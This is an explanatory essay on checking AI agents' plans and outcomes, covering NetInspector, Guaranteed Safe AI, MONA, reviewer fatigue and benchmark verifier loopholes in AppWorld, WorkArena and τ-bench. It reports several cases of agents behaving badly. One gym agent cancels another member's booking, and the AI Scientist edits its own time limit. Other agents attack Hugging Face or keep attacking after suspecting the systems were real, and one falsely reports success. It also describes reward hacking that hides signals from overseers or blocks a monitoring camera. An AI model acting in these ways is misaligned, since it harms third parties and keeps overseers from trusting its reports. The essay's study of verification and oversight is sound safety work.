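*NetInspector* (Zhang, Hu and Gu, 2026) tested how well language models check plans before they are carried out. One kind of failure involves group membership. Suppose a standing policy blocks all the dormitories, and a new request gives access to one named computer. The two conflict if the computer is in a dormitory, but neither text gives its location. A model given only these texts finds no overlap and approves the request.

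NetInspector keeps facts about the network separate from the language model that reasons about them. A database holds the network's layout, group memberships, access rules and bandwidth limits, and a state manager updates it whenever the network changes. The model cannot edit the database and can send it only six kinds of query, such as which computers belong to a group, which route traffic takes between two machines, and whether two time windows overlap. The model plans its queries, reads the results and then decides whether the request conflicts with a policy. The software does not accept a decision until the model has looked up at least one fact.

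The researchers used the layouts of real networks to build a test set of 2,224 cases, 437 of them violations. The table compares each model's results with a simple prompt to its results inside NetInspector.

| Model | Violations missed, simple prompt | Violations missed, NetInspector | False alarms, simple prompt | False alarms, NetInspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 172 | 19 | 57 | 29 |
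| GPT-5-mini | 133 | 53 | 5 | 24 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 146 | 66 | 11 | 56 |
| Qwen3-8B | 131 | 84 | 83 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 72 | 116 | 573 | 83 |

Lookups helped four of the five models catch more violations. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missed more with lookups, but without them it had raised too many false alarms to be usable. The choice of model still matters a great deal. Claude Haiku 4.5 missed about 4% of the violations and Gemini about 27%, so the paper's headline figure of about 3% describes only the best case.

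The comparison with other methods is less clear. According to the abstract, fine-tuned language models miss 35% to 48% of violations, but the evaluation gives this range for older tools without language models, and in the detailed results the fine-tuned model misses 57%. The comparison between prompts in the table is easier to trust because it compares each model with itself.

NetInspector also depends on hand-written rules. One rule in its instructions requires the model to declare a conflict when a group's guaranteed minimum bandwidth and its permitted maximum add up to the link's capacity. On a link that carries 100 megabits a second, a guarantee of 40 and a cap of 60 would count as a conflict. But a cap does not reserve any bandwidth, and the guarantee of 40 fits within 100, so a model that followed the rule perfectly would reject a harmless request.

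To save time, the system skips any policy that has no group, computer or other named item in common with the request. This removes about 90% of the comparisons, but checking a request against 100 policies still takes 22 to 107 seconds, depending on the model. Skipping policies this way may also miss conflicts. In one of the paper's examples, two flows of traffic with different endpoints pass through the same device, so a restriction on one affects the other. The system would skip this comparison unless the two requests shared some other name. The checks also compare policies two at a time, so they can miss several reservations that each fit on a link but together exceed its capacity. Zhang and colleagues expect more missed violations in production than in their synthetic tests.

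The same kind of lookup would have helped at the gym. A rule could allow an agent to cancel only its own user's bookings. The booking software would then have to look up who held the first place before it accepted the cancellation. This check requires only a reliable record of who owns each booking, not an understanding of queues or fairness.

### Predicting what a plan will do

Some rules can only be checked by predicting a plan's effects. Suppose the household adds a rule that no bedroom may fall below 14 degrees at night. The checker cannot look up how cold the bedrooms will get when plan B turns their radiators off, because nobody has tried that plan, so it has to predict the temperatures.

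A simple model treats a cooling room as losing heat in proportion to the difference between inside and outside. Its temperature after *t* hours is

*T*(*t*) = *T*out + (*T*₀ − *T*out) · e^(−*t*/τ),

where *T*₀ is the starting temperature, *T*out the temperature outside, and τ a number of hours that depends on the insulation. With 19 degrees inside, 2 degrees outside and τ = 20, the bedroom falls to 12.3 degrees after ten hours, and the checker rejects the plan. With τ = 40 it falls only to 15.2, and the plan passes. If nobody has measured the insulation, the checker can try every plausible value of τ and reject the plan when any of them breaks the rule. This is safer, but in a well-insulated house it means a false rejection.

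The model must also include the quantities that matter for judging the plan. Under plan D the hallway sensor stays at 19 degrees, so a check based only on the sensor's reading would approve the plan. To reject the lamp, the check needs a model that represents the temperature of the hallway air separately from the sensor's reading. The designer has to suspect that the two can differ to include both, and nobody had suspected the radio waves in Bird and Layzell's experiment.

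A search can also find and exploit errors in a prediction. Dharna and colleagues include a well-known case in their collection, which David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2018. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a neural network to predict what would happen next in the game Doom, then trained a controller to play inside those predictions instead of the game itself. The player has to dodge fireballs that monsters throw from across a room, and the score is how long the player survives.

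The controller found ways of moving that kept the monsters in the model from ever firing. It got excellent scores in the model but did badly in the real game, where the same movements did not stop the monsters from firing. Ha and Schmidhuber then made the model's predictions more random, so that the controller could not rely on any particular error. That helped, though too much randomness made the model too hard to learn from.

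A model can therefore correctly predict the results of nearly everything a player would normally do and still be wrong about the plan the search selects, just as the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. Testing the model on ordinary play would not reveal this weakness, because ordinary players do not move in the way that stops the monsters from firing. It is safer to check the plan with a separate model that is never used in the search, so that the search cannot favor plans that benefit from that model's errors. The two models may still share errors if they were trained on the same recordings.

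### The case for guaranteed safety

The most ambitious kind of advance check combines prediction with proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that dangerous AI systems should come with a quantitative guarantee of safety, as aircraft and nuclear power plants do. It argues that tests alone cannot give such a guarantee, because a system can pass every test somebody thought of and still fail on another input. The paper draws a comparison with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but the rate fell below 0.4% a decade after engineers understood the theory better.

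The proposal has three parts. The *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* produces evidence that the system meets the specification according to the world model. This evidence might be a proof that no violation can occur, or an upper limit on the probability of one. In the household, the cooling formula would belong to the world model and the 14-degree rule to the specification. The verifier would have to show that no permitted schedule lets a bedroom fall below 14 degrees.

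Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for world models, specifications and verifiers by rigor. The options for world models range from no model, through black-box simulators and models that experts have audited, to models with proven links to the laws of physics. Specifications range from people's general impressions to a complete description of everything humans might want in every context. The lower of the eleven levels for verifiers are kinds of testing. Only the top three, which at least bound how much the check has left uncovered, give the strong guarantees that Dalrymple and colleagues want.

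Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to critics who object that the world is too complicated to model well enough. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, so a poor model leads to a weak guarantee rather than a false one. Second, an AI system that can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans must be able to predict the world, which suggests that good enough models are possible. Third, any way of making AI safe rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model merely makes them explicit.

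The first reply comes with a calculation. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, then a plan that the verifier has proved safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^*n*.

With an error rate of one in a thousand and one step an hour, the chance of no errors is about 98% over a day but only 49% over a 30-day month. Tonight's schedule is therefore much easier to guarantee than a whole winter's, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest checking a system for a limited time and then checking it again. But the error rate has to hold in the states that the plan leads to. In Doom, the controller exploited the model's errors by steering towards states where the model was wrong, so an error rate measured in ordinary play would have been of little use.

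The reply about capable systems is less convincing. Checking for side effects means predicting everything else the user cares about, which is usually much more than a system has to predict to pursue a goal, since it needs to know only whether it will reach that goal. The gym agent moved its user up the list without any model of how this would affect the other members. A system can also learn by trial and error that something works without producing a model that people could inspect.

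The last reply is correct, but the resulting guarantee may still be of little use. Once the assumptions are written down, they may be so restrictive that hardly any real household meets them. Assumptions about people are the hardest to get right. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both accurate and easy to understand, so they propose specifying a range of possible behaviour and proving the plan safe for all of it. But if the range includes someone who leaves every window open in January, no heating plan will pass the check.

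Another objection is that nobody can write down what people want. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" is vague, that a proxy for it may fail once a system optimises for it, and that data on people's behaviour usually fits more than one account of their preferences. But they answer that most other approaches to safety also need a description of the goal. They also expect AI to help write better specifications, for instance by finding cases where two candidate rules give different answers.

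That last suggestion would work well at home. "The hallway is at least 19 degrees" and "every room is at least 19 degrees" sound similar to somebody typing a request. A program could search for a plan that satisfies one but not the other, find plan B, and ask the user which result is acceptable. The user then only has to recognise a cold bedroom, without having thought of it beforehand. The program wouldn't find plan C, because both rules ignore the car.

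Dalrymple and colleagues also require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, which would give the enchanted broom a stopping point.

The proposal looks strongest where people can say exactly what must not happen. Its examples include computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens. For household robots, the specification is still a list in ordinary English: clean rooms, fetch things, adapt to people's needs, and make sure no harm comes to them. A verifier could not use that list until somebody had defined "harm" in terms it could compute.

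### Recognising a bad plan

People can often judge a plan without a definition of harm. Liming Zhu, a research director at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, argued in 2026 that this is a reason to inspect an agent's plans before it acts. He wrote that it is hard to anticipate every strange strategy, but the problem is much easier to see once a plan includes "cancel somebody else's booking". Similarly, few people would think to forbid the controller from warming the sensor with the lamp, but most would object if they read that it intended to do so.

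Whether a reviewer objects to a harmful step depends on how the plan describes it. A person would object to cancelling somebody else's booking, but the agent's request to the gym's software might be to delete record 48213. To judge that request, the reviewer has to know whose record it is. The agent's own summary might leave this out, either because the agent doesn't know or because it has described the step as a test. The reviewer therefore needs an independent lookup like the one NetInspector performs.

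The timing of the review also matters. The gym agent may not have planned to cancel anything when Andrew asked his question. Its initial plan may have been only to find out whether he could move up the list, and a reviewer would have had no objection to that. When an agent discovers its options by trying them, a person or a program has to review each action that could do damage before the agent takes it.

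People cannot review every such action, so a second AI system might do it for them. Zhu describes Bengio's Scientist AI as a proposed powerful supervisor that pursues no goals of its own. It would estimate what is true and the possible consequences of a proposed action, and act as a guardrail around more independent agents.

Bengio's related work on world models, which Dalrymple and colleagues describe, suggests how this could work. The system does not settle on a single explanation of the data *D*. It keeps many explanations, or theories, *T*, weighted by how probable each is. The probability that an action does harm is then

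P(harm | action, *D*) = Σ P(*T* | *D*) · P(harm | action, *T*),

summed over all the theories. Suppose the supervisor thinks there is a 60% chance that record 48213 is a duplicate entry of the user's own, a 10% chance that it is a test entry, and a 30% chance that it belongs to another member. The likeliest explanation is harmless, and a system that relied on that alone would approve the deletion. Taking all three into account gives a 30% chance of harm, which is far too high for something nobody can undo. The supervisor should block the deletion, or find out whose record it is.

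The calculation still depends on the supervisor having thought of the other member. It also requires a threshold, and a strict one would block a lot of harmless work. Zhu gives an example of a false rejection with serious consequences. After OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to use leading AI models to analyse the attack. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defending against an attack from carrying one out.

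Context can mislead a supervisor in the other direction too. In another incident Zhu describes, Anthropic told its agents they were in a simulation when they had access to real systems. One model noticed signs that it might be on the open internet, but reasoned that this could be part of the exercise and continued its attack. A supervisor with the same briefing might well have reasoned the same way.

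Zhu accepts that the supervisor can be wrong, and CSIRO proposes combining the supervisor with software rules, monitoring, reversible actions and human approval for critical steps. This helps less if the checks make the same mistakes. If two checks each miss one bad plan in ten, and their mistakes are independent, one in a hundred gets past both. But if the second check misses six in ten of the bad plans that the first missed, six in a hundred get past both. Two language models trained on much the same text and given the same description of the situation are unlikely to make independent mistakes.

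### Training on approval

Approval can also shape a system during training. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a step with everything that follows from it. If moving a lamp in the afternoon leads to a low heating bill at the end of the month, training makes the system more likely to move the lamp, whether or not anyone approved of the move at the time.

MONA, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proposed in 2025, removes this credit. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An overseer looks at each step and judges whether it seems a good idea, taking its likely future effects into account. If *r*ₜ is the immediate reward at step *t*, ordinary training (ignoring any discount for delay) strengthens whatever raises

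*r*ₜ + *r*ₜ₊₁ + *r*ₜ₊₂ + …,

while MONA strengthens whatever raises

*r*ₜ + (the overseer's approval of step *t*).

Under MONA, the later saving on the bill gives the system no reason to move the lamp. An overseer who sees no good reason to put a lamp beside a thermostat won't approve of it, even without realising that it is a trick.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three small settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, which gave it a reason to write tests that were easy to pass. In the second, the model handled loan applications in two steps, and the first step could pass a hidden signal to the second. The third was a grid world in which an agent could block the camera meant to monitor it. Ordinary reinforcement learning led to reward hacking over several steps, and MONA prevented it, even though the overseer could not detect the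 hacking. The experiments show that the idea can work, but two of the three had only two steps, far fewer than an agent would take over days of work.

MONA does not prevent tricks that pay off within a single step. It also discourages plans whose value the overseer cannot foresee. An overseer who knew Go only as well as the players watching AlphaGo would probably have disapproved of Move 37, so training on that overseer's approval would have discouraged it. This loss is small for a household controller but could be large in research.

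### Long plans and hurried reviewers

A reviewer's approval is only as reliable as their understanding of the plan, and longer plans are harder to understand. A person can judge a single change to the heating at a glance, but a week of the earlier schedule, with five devices and six periods a day, contains 210 settings. Each setting may look reasonable even though together they leave the nursery cold on Thursday night.

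Unfamiliar plans are hard to understand even when they are short. Krenn and Zeilinger, both experts, needed several days to understand the experiment that reached ten dimensions of entanglement. A reviewer with only a minute would have had to approve or reject the design without understanding it.

Someone who has approved hundreds of harmless requests may also stop reading them out of habit. A high approval rate is hard to interpret, because careful and careless reviewers can have almost the same rate. Suppose one request in 200 is harmful. A perfectly careful reviewer would approve 99.5% of requests. A reviewer who approves nine out of ten without looking and reads the rest carefully would approve 99.95%, and would let through nine out of ten harmful requests.

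A better measure is how many bad plans a reviewer catches. An organisation could test this by mixing a few plans it knows are bad in with the real ones and counting how many of them the reviewer refuses, while making sure that none of the planted plans is carried out. The test also gives the reviewer a reason to keep reading the plans.

Another remedy is to ask for approval less often. Rules can settle most requests automatically and leave a person to decide those that are expensive, unusual or impossible to undo. The person might then see three requests a day instead of 200, but will never see a harmful request that the rules wrongly class as routine.

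### What a proof leaves open

No program can thoroughly check every possible agent, however much computing power it has. This follows from Rice's theorem, published in 1953, which states that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do.

For example, a controller might first run some arbitrary calculation and, if the calculation ever finishes, stop charging the car for good. To determine whether this controller keeps the 7:00 rule, a checker would have to determine whether the calculation finishes. Alan Turing had already shown that no program can do this for every calculation.

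*Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (Jilk, 2016) applies the theorem to agents. It describes an agent as a rule that picks the next action based on the agent's past actions and observations. Only some of these histories are acceptable, and the paper assumes that an agent with an acceptable history always has an acceptable next action. Even so, no procedure can determine for every agent whether it will always choose such an action. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys many theorems of this type and concludes that they rule out 100% guarantees of security.

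The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but people can still prove things about a particular program. Jilk points out that an agent that never acts is easy to prove safe. AutoTap can check its home automations because the devices have a limited number of states and the instructions have a very simple form. Proof is hardest for large agents that learn, since they may need a new proof every time they change.

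Another way around the theorem is to check each action instead of the agent's program. Jilk describes a separate component that receives the agent's history and its next proposed action, and allows the action only if it meets the rules. Developers could replace or retrain the agent without proving this component correct again. However, the agent must not be able to change the component in the way that the AI Scientist changed its own time limit.

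*Intent-Driven Computing* (McCann, 2026) builds this idea into a programming language. The paper comes from Mashin, which developed the language. A program in it can calculate anything, but it has no commands for sending an email, making a payment or deleting a record. It can only produce a short description of a proposed action, including the target and details. A separate part of the software compares the description with a policy and then allows it, denies it or refers it to a person. It also records the decision in a log where any later tampering can be detected.

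Rice's theorem does not prevent this check, because the software only has to decide whether one finite description satisfies the policy, not what the program might do in future. The policy could limit an agent that handles refunds to 100 euros per refund. The agent could still issue 200 refunds of 90 euros each unless the policy also limits the running total.

A correct decision about an action doesn't guarantee the intended effects. For example, a payment service may process an approved refund twice. Jilk calls attempts to validate outcomes in the physical world futile. He is right if he means validation with complete certainty, but ovens and lifts are very useful even though their makers can promise much less than that.

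McCann reports 454 theorems, all checked by a proof assistant, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical proof. The most important ones establish that no action can take effect unless the policy has allowed it. They hold whatever the policy allows, even if it lets any agent cancel any member's place in a gym class.

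## Checking the state that results

McCann's theorems concern actions, but an action that the policy allows can still produce the wrong state. An agent may send a payment request twice because the first confirmation was slow, or a heating schedule that looked sensible may leave a bedroom cold. NetInspector had to predict a request's effect on a network from its text. Once an agent has acted, a verifier can instead compare the records with how they stood before.

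### Applying the test to the household

Let *s*₀(*x*) be the value of an item *x* before the task and *s*₁(*x*) its value afterwards. An item might be the temperature of a room or the name on a booking. Let *R* be the items that the request is about, and *I* the items that may change freely, such as the time of the last update. A result passes if it meets both conditions:

- Postcondition: for every *x* in *R*, *s*₁(*x*) is as the user asked.
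- Frame condition: for every *x* outside *R* and *I*, *s*₁(*x*) = *s*₀(*x*).

The table gives illustrative records for the household that wanted a lower bill and a comfortable house.

| Item | Before | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly bill | 200 euros | 160 euros | 110 euros | 120 euros |
| Hallway | 19 °C | 19 °C | 19 °C | 19 °C |
| Bedrooms | 19 °C | 19 °C | 12 °C | 19 °C |
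| Car's charge at 7:00 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 5% |
| Charging hours | Evening | Night | Evening | None |

Suppose a programmer writes the postcondition as a bill below 200 euros and a hallway of at least 19 degrees. All three plans satisfy it. If the programmer extends the temperature requirement to every room, plan B fails, but plan C still passes because the user never mentioned the car.

The frame condition has to reject plan C, but if *I* is empty it also rejects plan A, which should pass. Plan C fails because of the car's charge, plan B because of the bedrooms, and plan A because it moved the charging to the night. No controller can lower a bill without changing something, so the programmer has to add the charging hours to *I*. Plan A then passes and the other two still fail. Plan B fails even if the postcondition covers only the hallway, so a frame condition can also make up for something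 the programmer forgot to include in the postcondition.

### The frame problem

In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes gave the name "frame problem" to the difficulty of saying what stays the same after an action. They were writing logical descriptions of actions so that a program could work out the results of a plan. To prove that one person could get into conversation with another by telephone, they had to add that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. With *n* actions and *m* facts, they might need *m* × *n* such statements. The household's five devices have four settings each, which makes 20 actions. With 200 facts about the house, a programmer might have to write 4,000 statements, nearly all of them obvious, such as "dimming the lamp does not open the garage".

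A verifier that compares records avoids most of this writing. It can compare every stored item without anyone naming each one, and the rule "nothing else may change" covers them all. But the rule needs exceptions, as plan A showed, and somebody has to foresee them.

The rule also has to allow for changes that the agent did not cause. From one month to the next, the weather may change, somebody may leave a window open, or the electricity supplier may raise its prices. To hold the agent responsible only for its own changes, a verifier would have to compare the result with what would have happened without the agent, which again requires prediction. Test designers avoid this problem by running each task in a simulated system where little or nothing changes unless the agent changes it.

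The comparison covers only what somebody records, so plan B passes if the household keeps no log of bedroom temperatures. It also covers only two moments. If a controller unlocks the front door at midnight and locks it again at six, the two records of the lock are the same.

### How AppWorld and τ-bench test a database

AppWorld (Trivedi et al., 2024) simulates everyday apps such as Venmo and Spotify. It has 750 tasks in nine apps, according to *When Interfaces Speak* (2026). Agents write programs that call the apps' functions, and each task has its own tests of how the database has changed.

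*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) describes a task in which a user has paid for a work dinner and the agent must send a Venmo payment request to each coworker who has not yet paid their share. The tests check the agent's answer, which database tables changed, and whether the agent edited or deleted any older request. They then match each new request to the expected share by its recipient. The task's author had to think of several frame conditions and write them down, and any change that no test covers goes undetected.

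*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) took a simpler approach. It simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. One language model plays the customer, while the agent under test changes orders or reservations through a fixed set of functions. A program then checks whether the final database is identical to the single expected outcome. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) explains that the program compares hashes, which are short codes computed from every table the agent can alter. A single extra order changes the hash, so the test covers the whole database and nobody has to list what should stay the same.

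In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. The agent passes if it returns the bottle, changes nothing else, and includes the figures 54.04 and 41.64 in its messages.

This check works only if every task has exactly one right result. Yao and colleagues drafted each customer's instructions, ran a GPT-4 Turbo agent, examined the results and revised the instructions until they were certain no ambiguity remained. They also warn that passing the check may not be enough. An agent that returns the bottle without asking the customer to confirm breaks the shop's rules but produces the same final database.

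*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a successor benchmark, keeps this database comparison and adds other kinds of test. In its new telecom tasks, the customer operates a simulated phone, and success depends only on whether certain statements about the final state are true, such as that the phone has service. An agent that restored service but also changed something those statements don't cover would presumably pass.

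### An audit of two verifiers

Abrich tested whether the verifiers in AppWorld and a second benchmark, WorkArena, detect unrequested changes. WorkArena (Drouin and colleagues, 2024) consists of browser tasks in ServiceNow, software that companies use for things like reporting faults and ordering equipment.

His method adapts mutation testing, in which programmers plant faults in a program to find out whether its tests detect them. He planted the faults in correct runs:

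1. He took the benchmark's reference solution, a series of actions that completes the task.
2. He changed one thing by hand. The edited run left out some work, used a wrong value, or did something extra.
3. A program carried out the edited run from a fresh starting state.
4. A separate check looked at what had changed.
5. The benchmark's own verifier, which he had not altered, graded the run.

A run counted as a confirmed false pass only if the verifier passed it and the separate check showed that the fault had caused its wrong effect. The separate check matters because an extra action can be harmless. If an agent likes a song twice on Spotify, the user may still end up with one liked song.

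| Planted fault | Benchmark | Runs graded | Rejected | Confirmed false passes | Other passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong work | AppWorld | 168 | 168 | 0 | 0 |
| Missing or wrong work | WorkArena | 93 | 84 | 0 | 9 |
| Unrequested change | AppWorld | 48 | 9 | 6 | 33 |
| Unrequested change | WorkArena | 36 | 0 | 36 | 0 |

Both verifiers checked the postcondition well. The nine WorkArena runs that left something out but still passed were correct, because the form already contained the right value. Abrich also gave each verifier correct runs of other tasks, including 118 that differed from the right task in only one detail, such as an amount or a recipient. The verifiers rejected all of them.

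The frame condition was the weak point. Abrich repeated the last action that wrote to the database in each of 48 AppWorld tasks, which were three variants each of 16 templates. In 33 tasks, the repeat added no write he could count, so he left those passes unconfirmed. In the other 15, it did add a write, and the tests rejected nine runs and passed six.

Three of the six were variants of the work-dinner task. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each owe 20 euros and the agent sends Cleo two requests. The test builds a list of new requests with one entry per recipient, so the second request to Cleo overwrites the first, and the list matches the expected one. In the other three, the agent added a song to a queue twice. That test compared the songs as a set, which ignores repeats.

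Abrich then added one test to each template. The dinner test required exactly one new request for each coworker who owed money, and the music test required the queue to grow by exactly the number of songs requested. The new tests rejected all six duplicates and accepted all six correct runs. They also accepted all 13 runs by real agents that had passed the old tests earlier. In one of those 13, however, the agent had started playing music that nobody had asked it to play. The new tests missed this, as the old ones had, because they check only the number of requests or songs added.

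WorkArena has a check for unrequested changes. A script in the web page sets a flag when an agent alters a field outside the task, and the verifier rejects the run if it finds the flag. But submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the flag. In 36 runs, Abrich filled in an extra field, submitted the form and then called the verifier once, and the verifier passed every run.

This describes an agent that fills in the field and submits the form in a single step. The software that runs WorkArena calls the verifier after every step, so an agent that takes smaller steps is checked more often. When Abrich ran the verifier after each field, it detected the extra field in all 12 runs that filled it first. When the extra field was filled last, the verifier detected it in the four runs where it was a drop-down menu, but gave full marks to the eight where it was a text field or a link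 to another record. This is probably because a text field registers a change only when the user leaves it, which in these runs happened on the click that submitted the form. A modified verifier that stored the flag outside the page rejected all 12 runs with an extra field and accepted all 12 correct runs.

### What the audit supports

The audit shows that these gaps exist but not how common such errors are, because Abrich wrote every edit by hand after reading the verifiers' code, and so looked where he expected to find them. The counts also overstate the number of separate discoveries. Variants of a template nearly always receive the same verdict, so the six false passes in AppWorld come from two faulty templates. The 36 runs in WorkArena cover 12 fields in two kinds of form. Abrich had planned 84 pairs of edited and correct runs, but 48 gave no usable result, mostly because one form assigns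 a new serial number every time.

Abrich, the only author, founded the company behind OpenAdapt.AI, whose software includes tools that check whether an automated action had its intended effect. He therefore has an interest in the problem looking serious. An earlier version of the paper counted nine runs that looked valid only because of a fault in his software. He found the fault himself, withdrew those results and published his code and evidence. A study by Sun (2026), which Abrich cites, is consistent with his findings. Sun altered correct final states in three benchmarks, and their verifiers rejected 100 of 110 harmful alterations. The ten they missed were all changes outside the task.

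Agents created a payment request in 249 of AppWorld's published runs from 2024, and in 29 of those they made the same request twice. The database held two identical requests in six of the 29 runs, and the second call may not have taken effect in the rest. All 29 failed the tests. An agent may well repeat a request when it cannot tell whether the first attempt worked.

The gap matters more when developers train agents on the verifier's verdicts, because the verifier then defines the goal. Three recent training methods use a set of 90 AppWorld tasks that includes the three dinner tasks, and under all three an agent that asks Cleo twice would earn the full reward. Training would not encourage the duplicate request, but it also would not correct an agent that had learned to make it. Abrich trained no agent, so it is unknown whether agents trained with these methods would learn to ask twice.

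### Scoring the whole difference

Instead of adding tests one at a time, a designer can compare everything and require an explanation for each change. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, built a benchmark on this rule. They made working copies of four services that offices use: Slack for messages, Box for files, Linear for managing projects and Google Calendar. A program records every table before and after the task. If *T*₀ and *T*₁ are the sets of records at those two times, the records the agent added and deleted are

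added = *T*₁ ∖ *T*₀ and deleted = *T*₀ ∖ *T*₁,

where ∖ means "without". If a record has the same identifying number in both sets but different contents, the program counts it as modified. Every change must then either match one that the task's author listed or involve only fields on a short list of exceptions, such as the time of the last update. Any other change fails the task.

In one task, a user has two copies of a text file about Argentina's economic crisis, one of them in the wrong folder. The agent must delete the misfiled copy, read the other and add a tag if it mentions Argentina. The expected difference is one deletion and one new tag. An agent that also tidied the folder would score zero, even if it handled both files correctly. The rule would also catch the second request to Cleo, because it specifies how many times each listed change should occur.

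Pysklo and colleagues ran nine models on the benchmark's 224 tasks without giving the models any documentation of the services. A model's score is the share of expected changes it got right, with no credit for any task in which it also changed something else. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 88.1 and Llama 4 Scout scored 38.0. All nine models date from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the best current agents would do. Both missed changes and side effects lower the score, so it doesn't show how often an agent failed only because of a side effect.

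The test checks the resulting state and ignores what the agent says it has done. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to organise files into a "hub", a feature Box had recently introduced. It tried an unsuitable function, got an empty reply and reported success, but the records showed no hub.

τ-bench requires the entire database to match, so Pysklo and colleagues are wrong to claim that it checks only the requested changes and misses others. Unlike τ-bench, Agent-Diff lets the test writer list exceptions and describe a result partially, for example by requiring a message to contain a certain word, so it can accept more than one final state.

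Even a complete comparison of the tables misses any effect they don't record. Pysklo and colleagues treat notifications as internal to each service and leave them out. For Cleo, though, the second notification was probably the annoying part. An agent that edits a calendar event six times before getting it right might leave the calendar correct but send everyone invited six messages.

### The airline ticket

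A verifier can also reject a result that somebody wants. In one τ²-bench task, a distressed customer wants to change a flight on a basic economy ticket, which the airline's policy forbids. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two thirds* describes how the model, released in November 2025, found a way to do it within the policy. Passengers on any ticket could move to a higher cabin, so it could upgrade the ticket and then change the flight under the rules for the new class. The benchmark scored this as a failure because the expected response was a refusal.

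Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes the route as "insightful (and legitimate)". But Anthropic's system card, a longer report on the model's tests, calls the behaviour "loophole exploitation" in passages quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.5*. According to those passages, the model stopped using the route once the policy explicitly stated that it was meant to prevent any path to a change.

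Whether this was a false rejection depends on what the airline wanted. An airline happy to sell an upgrade would have welcomed the result, while one that wanted to hold passengers to the flight they had booked would not. In the second case, though, the rule was missing from the airline's policy, so the verifier was enforcing a rule the agent had never seen. The case for calling it a false rejection seems stronger, because the agent was instructed to follow the policy. The original τ-bench paper illustrates its airline tasks with an agent that refuses to change a basic economy flight and offers to cancel and rebook, so the benchmark did not treat every way around the restriction as wrong.

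The test failed because it assumed a single outcome. Yao and colleagues had looked for ambiguities by running GPT-4 Turbo, so they could find only the outcomes it reached. A more capable model searches more widely and reaches outcomes they never judged acceptable or unacceptable. The same test that was accurate in 2024 can therefore start rejecting good work as models improve.

### Why stricter tests reject more good results

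Suppose a database has 1,000 fields that have nothing to do with the request. In a run that the user would accept, each has one chance in 1,000 of changing for some harmless reason, independently of the others. The chance that none of them changes is

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37,

so a test that requires all of them to stay the same rejects 63% of acceptable runs. If the programmer exempts 900 of the fields, the rate drops to about 10%, but a harmful change to any of those 900 now passes.

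Wrong rejections already seem fairly common. Dong and colleagues (2026), cited by Abrich, examined 150 failing verdicts from five benchmarks for computer-using agents, including WorkArena, and found that 15.3% were wrong. They did not examine passing verdicts, so we can't tell from their study whether false passes are more or less common.

The extra count for the dinner task rejected no correct run because nobody wants to be asked twice, so every acceptable result meets that condition. A condition that all acceptable results meet causes no false rejections, but someone has to think of it, and the frame problem makes it unlikely that anyone will think of all such conditions.

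Which error does more harm depends on what the verifier is for. In training, an agent can learn from a false pass that asking Cleo twice is fine, while a false rejection discourages solutions like Krenn's tenth dimension. For a household controller, wrongly accepting plan C could make somebody miss a flight, while wrongly rejecting plan A loses the household 40 euros a month.

The evidence so far is discouraging for replacing fixed tests with language models, which might be better at telling harmless changes from harmful ones. Abrich cites AgentHorizon, a benchmark in which models judged recordings of agents at work. GPT-5.5 did best on the 232 runs with bad side effects, correctly identifying the kind of mistake in 24.1% of them.

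In everyday use, the system can show the user a list of what changed instead of deciding alone. The list is usually short. At the gym, it would have had two lines, one showing that Andrew moved up a place and one showing that another member was removed. Showing an unwanted change doesn't guarantee that anybody can still reverse it.

### Keeping a network in its intended state

All these tests check the state only once, when the task ends. A heating schedule or a computer network has to stay correct afterwards, so a single check is not enough.

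In intent-based networking, an operator states the outcome a network should provide, such as enough capacity for video at all times, and software works out the settings. RFC 9315 (Internet Research Task Force, 2022) separates carrying out an intent (fulfilment) from making sure the network continues to comply with it (assurance). Fulfilment itself involves both changing the settings and getting the service to work, which are easy to confuse. In *SoK*, a review of 139 groups of papers on network control, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that a device's acknowledgement of a new setting is not evidence that the service works.

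In *IntAgent* (Soliman, Refaey and colleagues, 2026), an operator told an agent to raise the data rate for streaming by 20% between 4:27 and 4:30 on weekday afternoons. The agent planned and scheduled the change, and included a step to verify the new configuration. That step can confirm that the setting changed, but not that anyone's video improved. The agent ran on a small language model and, Soliman and colleagues report, regularly made things up, which is a good reason to check its work by measurement rather than rely on its own summary.

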